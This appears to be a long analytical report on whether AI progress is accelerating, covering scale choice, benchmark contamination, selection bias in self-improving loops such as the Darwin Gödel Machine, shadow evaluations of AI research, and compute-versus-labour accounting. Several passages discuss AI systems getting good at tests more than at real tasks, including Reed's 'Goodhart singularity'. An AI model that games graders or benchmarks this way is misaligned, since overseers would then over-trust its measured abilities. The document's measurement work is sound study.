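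Suppose the ability θ of a company's best model is 0, 1, 2 and 4 in four successive years. Ability rose by one unit a year at first and by two in the last year, so the acceleration factor is 2. Now suppose one person prefers to report ln(1 + θ) and another prefers θ².

| Scale | Scores in successive years | Average gain, first two years | Gain, last year | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
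| θ | 0, 1, 2, 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| ln(1 + θ) | 0, 0.69, 1.10, 1.61 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| θ squared | 0, 1, 4, 16 | 2 | 12 | 6 |

All three scales rank the four models identically, but progress slowed slightly on the second and became six times as fast on the third. More data of the same kind wouldn't show which scale is right, because we can reshape the curve to match each one and still predict exactly the same test scores. The Indian Express reported a 1.9-fold acceleration for Anthropic's models, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That estimate also depends on treating points on the company's index as equal steps.

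Even with familiar units, whether progress appears to speed up or slow down can depend on the unit chosen. Suppose a model's score on a benchmark goes from 50% to 80% and then to 95%. In percentage points, the gains are 30 and 15, so progress halved. In log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, the score goes from 0 to 1.39 to 2.94. The gains are then 1.39 and 1.56, so progress sped up by about 12%. Similarly, a time horizon that goes from 1 hour to 2 to 4 has accelerated in hours but grown steadily in doublings.

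In item response theory, the log-odds of success equal a(θ − b), so each extra unit of ability (θ) adds the same amount to the log-odds on a given benchmark. Epoch AI accordingly describes ECI as linear, and writes that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But Stanford AIMS Lab points out that when questions differ in discrimination (a), the same gap in ability produces a larger gap in log-odds on some questions than on others. The data then don't supply a common unit, and the scale has equal steps only because the modeller assumed a particular curve.

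Ho and colleagues also tried a curve in which scores rise in a straight line from 0% to 100%, and it fitted their data about as well as the S-shaped one. On a single benchmark, the rise from 80% to 95% would be half as large as the rise from 50% to 80% under the straight line, but slightly larger under the S-shaped curve. This difference should shrink when many benchmarks overlap, because the two curves are similar in the middle of the range. It would be largest where only one or two benchmarks are hard enough to be useful, as is usually the case for the newest models.

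Researchers can test for equal steps without assuming a curve. Suppose model B does exactly as well on a hard question as model A does on an easy one. The gap in ability between A and B then matches the gap in difficulty between the questions. If model C does as well on the hard question as B does on the easy one, the step from B to C is the same size as the step from A to B. The test is whether other pairs of questions give the same result. If they do, the steps are equal in a sense that rules out rescalings like the ones in the table. If they don't, no single scale with equal steps fits those models and questions.

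Stanford AIMS Lab notes that this test is practical for AI, though it never was for people. A person who sees the same question 100 times will remember it, but a model can answer it afresh each time, so researchers can measure its chance of success directly. They would need results for individual questions, but many benchmarks publish only overall averages, so Ho and colleagues used those.

Even a scale that passed might not have the right units for self-improvement, because equal gains in the ability to answer questions may not bring equal gains in usefulness to researchers. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether one extra ECI point makes AI research 15% more productive. The answer could be yes at around 150 points and no at around 170, or the reverse.

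### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Despite these problems, several measures show a faster trend from about the same time. Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the abilities of the best models and estimated from the data where the lines met. The second line began in April 2024 and was 1.95 times as steep as the first. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives similar figures for ECI, with growth 90% faster from April 2024. It finds a smaller acceleration of 40% for METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024.

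A line with a bend in it will almost always fit past data better than a straight one, so in the test described earlier, Epoch AI judged curves by their predictions. Its four measures were ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark. For each measure, it fitted eight curves to the earliest models' results and used them to predict the later ones. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date. Epoch then added one result at a time, refitting and predicting again, until it reached the end of the data. It compared the curves mainly by their average error over the next six months.

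Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, partly because a company that releases models more often can appear to be improving faster. Its main conclusions held in all four.

For the first three measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. That benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't focused their recent training on such conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

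Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. This matters for the fast and slow hypotheses because two straight lines describe a single step up to a faster, steady pace, whereas some of the other curves describe a pace that keeps rising. The test gives good reason to reject one constant pace since 2023, but it doesn't show which kind of acceleration occurred.

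The best defence of these results is that the two measures roughly agree despite using different units. METR's scale is based on human working time and ECI's on benchmark scores, so there is no obvious reason for both to be distorted at the same point. Ho and colleagues found that, in a linear fit, their ability scores account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. Equal steps in ability score therefore correspond to roughly equal steps in the logarithm of the horizon, which we wouldn't expect if the spacing of either scale were arbitrary.

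Two scales can still be wrong in the same way. If both exaggerate gains above the level of GPT-4, both will show an acceleration when models pass that level. We could check this by looking at companies that are a year behind. If the scale caused the acceleration, their models would also appear to improve faster on reaching that level, whatever methods they used, whereas an acceleration caused by new methods would appear when each company adopted them. Epoch AI's separate trend lines for reasoning and other models fit a change in methods better, but this evidence is weak because the two groups' scores barely overlap. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model from 2025, slightly below o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models.

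Agreement between measures is stronger evidence that progress sped up when their errors are independent. Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting a doubling of pace on simulated data that contained no acceleration, and it gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average. As a rough calculation, if we start at 50% confidence that progress sped up and assume the method never misses a real doubling, one alarm should raise our confidence to about 72%. Three alarms from independent measures should raise it to about 95%, but three alarms from measures that share all their errors should leave it at 72%.

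The real measures are somewhere in between. They cover many of the same models, and all three that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers easily and companies have deliberately trained for improvement. The mathematics index also draws on FrontierMath and other benchmarks that Ho and colleagues had already included in theirs. Epoch AI's test is more careful than the method with the 38% error rate, so around 90% confidence that progress on this kind of work sped up in 2024 seems fair. The size of the speedup is much less certain. Estimates range from 1.4 to about 3 times the earlier pace, partly because they divide the models into "before" and "after" differently, and all of them assume that the steps are equal.

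## Is a higher score a gain in ability?

Even on a scale with equal steps, a score can rise for reasons other than ability. Because an acceleration factor is a ratio, these other causes distort it only if their effect changes over time. Suppose a laboratory's models gain 10 points a year from improved ability and another 2 from training aimed at the tests. The measured pace is 12 points each year, and the acceleration factor is correctly 1. If the extra training instead adds 2 points one year and 10 the next, the measured pace rises from 12 to 20 and the factor is about 1.7, although ability rose no faster than before.

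### What else raises a score

The simplest reason a score can rise without a gain in ability is that the model has already seen the questions. Researchers post benchmarks online and companies train on text from the web, so the answers can end up in the training data. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) think this is likely for SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming problems from open-source projects. The usual check is to keep some questions private. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) describes an exam with 2,700 public questions and a further private set. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it has probably memorised some of them. But this comparison misses anything that raises both scores, such as practice on questions of the same kind.

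Companies provide that kind of practice deliberately. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites Mechanize, a firm that builds training environments, which are practice tasks with automatic grading. Mechanize says one engineer spends a week on each environment to fix one failure seen in a leading model. The model does get better at that task. However, a benchmark is meant to represent many tasks it doesn't contain, so it will exaggerate progress if companies mostly fix the failures that benchmarks reveal.

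Researchers can check whether a higher score reflects a gain in ability by using a new test built in a different way. But a low score may only mean that the new test is harder, and companies can start training for it once it's public. Outsiders also can't see how much each company tunes its models. In *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, Rodriguez reports METR's suggestion that Anthropic's gains may look less exceptional beside those of other companies because the other companies tuned their models more closely to the tests.

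A third cause is the scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory. A better scaffold can raise the score of an unchanged model. That is a gain for anyone who uses the scaffold, but it doesn't show that the model improved. Testing every model in the same scaffold avoids this problem, but the scaffold may suit some models better than others. In a pilot for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.3 Codex couldn't use their chosen scaffold effectively, so they switched to Claude Opus 4.8.

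Using more computation on each answer also raises scores. If a model solves a problem half the time, at least one of four independent attempts will be correct 94% of the time, so a reliable way of picking out the correct answer raises the score from 50% to 94%. Evaluators can check for this by reporting what each score cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a version of this check called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which spending on an AI agent and on a human yields the same improvement. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and got horizons between $0 and $3,300 for six models. The human side of the comparison is very uncertain because it relies on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimate of how long each past improvement took.

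Finally, work can satisfy the grader without being good. SWE-bench grades a code change by running automated tests. METR (2026) found that the people who maintain the projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed. According to The Decoder, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes. These rejections don't imply that the agents often cheated, since maintainers also care about things that the tests don't cover. Expert review is a good check, but it is slow, experts disagree, and it can be too harsh. METR points out that the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would.

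### Choosing winners by score

A self-improving loop makes all of this worse because it produces many variants of a system, keeps the highest scorers, and reports the winner's score as the gain. Anything that raises a variant's score, including luck, makes the loop more likely to keep it, whether or not the higher score reflects ability.

Suppose a loop produces 80 variants that are all equally able, with a 50% chance of solving any task, and tests each on 200 tasks. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 points. The highest of 80 independent scores will be about 2.4 standard errors above the average, so the best variant should score about 58.6%. The loop would appear to have gained 8.6 points even though ability had not improved.

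The effect is smaller when some tasks are much harder than others. If every variant has a 90% chance of solving each task in one half of the set and a 10% chance for each task in the other half, the average is still 50%, but the standard error falls to 2.1 points and the winner's lead from luck falls to about 5 points.

Testing the winner again on new tasks removes the bias, and in this example its expected score would fall back to 50%. Running it again on the same 200 tasks is a weaker check, because it would expose a lucky run but not a design that happens to suit those tasks. The difference matters over many generations, since a variant's descendants inherit its code but not its lucky run. Once the loop uses the new tasks to decide which variants to keep, testing on them no longer removes the bias.

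In METR's NanoGPT test, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both seemed to have made training faster, but METR checked and found that the gains were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known experiment of this kind is the Darwin Gödel Machine, by Zhang and colleagues. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses benchmark scores instead. It starts with one simple coding agent. In each of 80 rounds, it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive.

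The underlying language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench experiment, never changes. All of the improvement comes from changes to the scaffold, such as a tool that edits a few lines instead of replacing a whole file.

| Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench tasks used for selection | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot (a second coding benchmark), 50 tasks used for selection | 14.0% | 38.0% |
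| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Agent selected on SWE-bench, run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Agent selected on SWE-bench, run with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Agent selected on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Agent selected on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Luck can't explain a 30-point gain on SWE-bench, but it may explain part of the gain on Polyglot, which shrank from 24 points on 50 tasks to 16.5 on the full benchmark. The standard error of the winning score on 50 tasks is about 7 points, so a drop of that size is unsurprising.

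The transfer tests are good evidence that some of the new tools are generally useful. The agent selected on SWE-bench did nearly as well on Polyglot as the agent selected on Polyglot. The agent selected on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench, about the standard error of the difference between two such scores on 200 tasks. The tests with other language models used SWE-bench again, so they can't show whether the tools suit that benchmark in particular. The improved agents also learned to attempt a task several times and have another model choose the best attempt, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

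The most relevant question for the fast and slow hypotheses is whether agents that code better are also better at improving themselves. Zhang and colleagues assume so, and they compared their full system with a version in which the original agent made all the modifications. That version's progress tapered off quickly while the full system kept improving, which suggests that there was some feedback. But the comparison measured both versions by the score used for selection, and 80 rounds with a fixed model and a fixed search procedure are too limited to show whether each doubling would come sooner than the last. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search by the productivity of whole lineages, which is closer to measuring the ability to improve.

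Reed thinks the same problem would affect a whole company. Reed argues that models get good at what they can practise, and that for most jobs the records needed for practice don't exist. Automated researchers couldn't simulate the missing experience either, because they couldn't tell whether they were succeeding at jobs they didn't yet understand. AI systems that improved themselves inside a data centre would therefore seem to approach superintelligence while mostly getting better at tests. Reed calls this a Goodhart singularity, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

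This argument is stronger about superintelligence in every field than about AI research. An AI company runs real experiments every day, so AI research is one of the few jobs where it gets plenty of feedback. Even if Reed is right about running a large company or designing drones, algorithmic efficiency could still double faster and faster. Reed also accepts that practice on one kind of task may carry over to others better than the argument assumes.

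### Research without an answer key

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI research directly, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the central question of a good paper that wasn't yet public, gave it to an AI agent, and asked the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't have memorised the answer and had no automatic grader to exploit.

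They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when the input to a tabular-data model no longer resembles the data it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, and further credit for running experiments on each question.

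The authors rejected both the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own early ones, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. In the other, the agent tried a few signals that failed and concluded that no such signal existed. Both runs ended with more than half the model budget unspent. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewers, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

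The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem without help. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a forecast about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The rejections were less surprising, since the median forecast was only a 30% chance that a paper would get a "weak accept" or better.

Two questions are a very small sample. A system that could write an acceptable paper 70% of the time would still fail twice in a row 9% of the time. Such a high success rate is unlikely, because both projects scored low and failed in similar ways, and a further run with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same problems. But the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team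 are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is this open-ended.

METR found a similar weakness in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

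These results show that high scores on well-specified tasks (those with a clear goal and a result that can be graded automatically or against a rubric) don't guarantee good research. They provide little evidence about the rate of improvement, because ability can be low today and still be growing fast. To measure that rate, researchers would have to repeat shadow evaluations with successive models, on questions of similar difficulty. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers.

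### Use inside OpenAI and Google

Records of how companies use their own agents cover far more work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates by type of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

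Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares such data with what benchmarks would suggest. The longest tasks that agents completed 80% of the time took people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for impossible requests and faulty tools. METR time horizons extrapolated from capability indexes are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, or roughly 6 and 9 hours. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend.

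Part of the gap comes from how people time the tasks. METR's times are for generally skilled people, and Naam notes that a specialist may be up to ten times faster. If the companies' estimates assume specialists, this difference could reduce the gap to three- or fourfold. The rest may come from vague instructions, messy code and the other difficulties of real work.

The slow growth depends heavily on choosing an 80% success rate. As a rough check, we can fit METR's S-shaped curve to OpenAI's figures, treating the two groups as 3-hour and 6-hour tasks.

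| Success rate | Task length, March 2026 | Task length, October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data, so they could easily be wrong, although October's is close to Naam's. If the pattern is real, agents improved much more on long tasks than on short ones, where they still failed fairly often. Which row matters more depends on how easily people can check the work. An agent that succeeds half the time is very useful if a researcher can spot its failures in a minute, but much less so if checking takes as long as doing the task. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

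Usage data have a selection problem because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in those choices may explain part of the improvement. The success rate rises without any gain in ability if researchers learn which tasks agents do well, but it understates the gain if they come to trust agents with vaguer and harder work. A company could separate these effects from changes in ability by testing old and new models on the same random sample of past tasks.

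Models are somewhat unreliable even on very easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Small error rates add up in long projects. If each of 20 steps has an independent 97% chance of going right, there is only a 54% chance that all 20 will.

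The exam probably exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so they selected for failure just as a self-improving loop selects for success. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and visual perception matters less in AI research than text and code do. Extra reasoning helped much less with those questions than with text questions, so using more computation per answer can raise one score while barely changing another.

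### When scores understate progress

Benchmarks can also understate progress. OpenAI found that some coding benchmarks can reject valid solutions because their tests check for one particular fix. A model that solves such a problem another way gets no credit, so a gain in ability may not raise the score.

The most striking example is from mathematics. In September 2026, The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reported that an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for roughly 90 years. It is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Yet according to Rodriguez, METR noted that models' scores on mathematics benchmarks had not been rising much faster while AI was solving such problems.

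A model's benchmark score can barely change while the best it can do improves a lot. One reason may be saturation. Another is that the score is an average over many problems, usually with limited computation for each, whereas a company trying to solve a famous problem needs only one success, can use far more computation, and can discard failed attempts.

These proofs are strong evidence against the view that AI progress is mostly an artefact of tests. The model had no existing answer to memorise, and picking the best of many attempts doesn't make a wrong proof right. But people and computers can check a proof in a way that they can't check the choice of a promising research direction. We also can't calculate an acceleration factor from the proofs, because open problems differ enormously in difficulty and companies rarely publish how many they tried and failed to solve.

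## How much of the gain comes from more computing power?

Even if a company's models are improving faster than before, the cause may just be that it has more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year.

### Four uses for extra chips

A company can use extra chips to raise the measured ability of its models in four ways. It can make its training runs larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute is growing about fivefold a year for the models that use the most. The company can also run more experiments to find better methods sooner, let a finished model compute for longer on each answer, as reasoning models do, and run more AI agents on research at once.

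Analysts usually subtract only training compute, because outside estimates of it go back many years. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend running AI agents for research.

| Use of extra chips | Effect | Does subtracting training compute remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs | The next model is more capable | Yes |
| More experiments | Researchers find better methods sooner | No, it looks like better research |
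| More computation per answer | The same model scores higher | No, it looks like a more efficient model |
| More AI workers | More research happens at once | No, it looks like more useful AI |

For example, suppose a company trains a new model with five times the compute it used for its previous one. Matching the new model with the old methods would have taken 15 times the previous model's training compute, so an analyst divides 15 by 5 and concludes that algorithmic efficiency tripled. But if longer computation per answer accounts for a factor of 1.5 and extra experiments for another 1.5, only a factor of about 1.3 is left for everything else, including any help from AI. METR ruled out training compute as the cause of Anthropic's recent acceleration, but not the other three uses of compute.

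Adding AI workers is hard to classify because it is partly self-improvement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares efficiency gains to population growth among automated researchers, since a more efficient model lets a company run more of them on the same chips. That growth is part of the feedback loop. A company can also add AI workers by buying more chips, but that growth stops when the buying stops. Someone who only counts agents can't tell which kind of growth occurred.

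More AI workers may not help much either. Cunningham and colleagues report that agents' results in METR's NanoGPT test levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than the returns to spending on people.

### Efficiency as a remainder

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they calculate it as the part of the gain that training compute doesn't explain. Economists do the same when they attribute to technology the economic growth that extra workers and machines don't explain, which they call the Solow residual. But any residual also contains the effects of every input the analyst left out and every error in the inputs they included.

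In the best-known estimate, from 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues found that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* notes that Ho's team tried dozens of formulas, which gave a wide range of rates. With updated data, the estimate's 95% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The estimate also covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

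In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed this and later estimates, which use two main methods. One is to choose a level of ability and measure how much less compute later models need to reach it. This method can be very inaccurate when there are few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that saving over a year would imply an efficiency gain of about 240-million-fold.

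The other method fits a formula that relates ability to training compute and release date. The 2024 estimate assumed that all companies have equally good methods at any one time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) suggests that their methods differ widely, since one developer can need up to 61 times as much compute as another to reach the same ability. If companies with bigger budgets tend to have better or worse methods, the formula mixes up the effect of methods with the effect of compute. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that the error could go in either direction, and that true progress could be as much as nine times slower than Ho and colleagues estimated.

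*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes most progress in the best models to compute. It estimates that their training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while methods that spread through the industry made training 7.5 times as efficient. Compute therefore doubled about 12 times, and efficiency from shared methods doubled about 3 times.

Different ways of fitting the same benchmark scores can also give very different answers. Epoch AI reports that one set of scores gave 6-fold growth in efficiency a year with the main method and 20-fold with a simpler one. Its own best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Predictions depend heavily on this growth rate. Tadepalli simulated whether progress would keep accelerating if chips and staff stayed fixed, and found that knowing the rate would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, compared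 with 24% for knowing all the other inputs.

### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the assumption behind effective compute, that a better method helps small training runs as much as large ones. They took a small modern language model, removed improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than half. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as one with none.

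Adding published estimates for improvements the experiments hadn't covered, such as better data, brought the total to about 76-fold for small training runs. The 2024 estimate implies a roughly 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

Much of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues varied the size of the runs. They compared the Transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and nearly all language models now use, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023 gives a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributes a further factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale, and everything else contributes a factor of about 2.6.

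In the 2026 revision of the paper, these gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, or nearly 12 doublings. The two changes that depend on scale account for more than 10 of those doublings, or 88%. The 2024 estimate is 6.5 times this total.

Suppose nobody invents anything new, and companies train the same Transformer design with about four times as much compute each year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the design's efficiency would appear to grow by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage increases with scale, but wouldn't grow at all compared with an ordinary Transformer. An analyst could therefore find that algorithmic progress had sped up when companies had only started scaling up their training runs faster.

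The exact figures are uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to a training budget more than 100,000 times that of their largest LSTM run. They also found very little research on how to train large LSTMs well, and better settings might narrow the gap. But Cunningham and colleagues consider this paper conclusive evidence that the gains have depended on scale.

It is less clear what this means for a company whose supply of chips has stopped growing. In the extreme case where better methods are useless without larger training runs, self-improvement would soon stall. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation, that researchers found methods suited to large runs because they expected to have more chips each year. With a fixed supply, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university researchers already do. The past record probably overstates how much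 efficiency would have grown with a fixed supply of chips, but we can't tell by how much.

### Better data

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency usually include the effect of better training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that better data has mattered far more than most changes to algorithms in recent years.

Epoch AI finds this plausible because the algorithms haven't changed enough to explain the measured gains. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency grew 10-fold a year, the later model should be about a million times as efficient, but the two designs are fairly similar. Epoch AI also points out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains that depend on scale.

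Gundlach and colleagues put the effect of data much lower, at no more than threefold, because most older web datasets they looked at were within a factor of three of one another. However, they measure efficiency by how well a model predicts text. Data made for particular tasks, such as programming, can raise benchmark scores a lot without making a model much better at predicting ordinary text, so both views could be right about different measures.

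Some of the gain from data is a gain from compute. In distillation, a company trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability and took about 3% as much compute to train. Analysts typically count only the small model's training compute, so the saving looks like an improvement in method even though it depended on the compute used to train the larger model.

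Whether better data can sustain a feedback loop depends on who can produce it. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering web text gives a one-time boost, but that AI systems could help design new practice tasks. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that the loop doesn't need a growing supply of data, because software progress means getting the same ability from less data as well as less compute. That is true by definition, but if human experts produced much past progress by writing better data, we still need to know whether AI can take over that work.

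### Three explanations for the same history

Even perfect figures for algorithmic efficiency wouldn't tell us how much of its growth came from experiment compute and how much from researchers' work. Suppose efficiency (A) depends on experiment compute (K) and labour (L) as follows:

A = K^a × L^b

The exponents a and b set how much each input matters. If b is 0.5, for example, quadrupling labour doubles efficiency. The formula also implies that the growth rate of A equals a times the growth rate of K plus b times the growth rate of L.

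Suppose K grows at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year, L at 0.85 and A at 1.1, so experiment compute multiplies by about 3.7 each year, labour by 2.3 and efficiency by 3. These rates are close to the real ones, since Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at the leading companies grow twofold to threefold a year. This gives one equation with two unknowns, 1.1 = 1.3a + 0.85b, so many pairs of values fit.

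| Explanation | a | b | Effect on efficiency of ten times the labour, with the same chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only compute mattered | 0.85 | 0 | None |
| Both mattered | 0.5 | 0.53 | 3.4-fold |
| Only labour mattered | 0 | 1.29 | About 20-fold |

All three explanations fit the past equally well, but they predict very different results if AI supplies ten times the labour. To tell them apart, we need cases in which compute and labour grew at different relative rates, such as a company that doubled its research staff but kept the same chips. Such cases are rare because companies that raise more money usually spend it on both. Another decade of the same growth wouldn't help, because all three explanations would fit that equally well too.

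Comparisons between companies are also hard to interpret, because a company with unusually good methods can attract both money for chips and talented staff. Its inputs may therefore be partly a result of its efficiency.

### Can more thinking replace more experiments?

The formula above also assumes that extra labour is equally useful however scarce compute is. In practice, researchers who can't test their ideas may run out of useful things to do. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Here, σ is the percentage by which a company increases its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above one, the inputs are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. If it is below one, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits progress. At zero, a company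 needs them in a fixed proportion, like left and right shoes.

A common formula for research output (R) is:

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Suppose K, L and R all equal 1 today. If K stays at 1 and L grows, the formula gives these speedups:

| σ | ρ | Ten times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
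| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speedup at somewhere between 2-fold and 100-fold. But the estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital typically varied only about twofold. The table suggests why this narrow range is a problem, since its rows differ much less at ten times the labour than at 1,000 times.

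In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first serious attempt to estimate σ for AI research. They collected 27 company-years of data on wages, staff, chip prices and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute got cheaper relative to wages.

The first version of the model uses compute itself as the input and gives σ = 2.58, so labour and compute are strong substitutes. The second uses the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so it appears that more labour doesn't help without more experiments, and vice versa.

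The answers differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions. Compute got much cheaper relative to wages, and wages fell as a share of spending, as we would expect if companies were replacing labour with compute. But models grew so quickly that an experiment close to full size got more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a larger share on compute, which suggests that they couldn't use people instead.

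The data are too weak to show which of these answers is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. In the second version, this assumption makes research compute cancel out of the estimate of σ, so the result depends only on whether companies with a given amount of training compute employed fewer people when wages rose relative to chip prices. A constant ratio also means that the number of full-size experiments never changes, although they wanted to measure the effect of that number.

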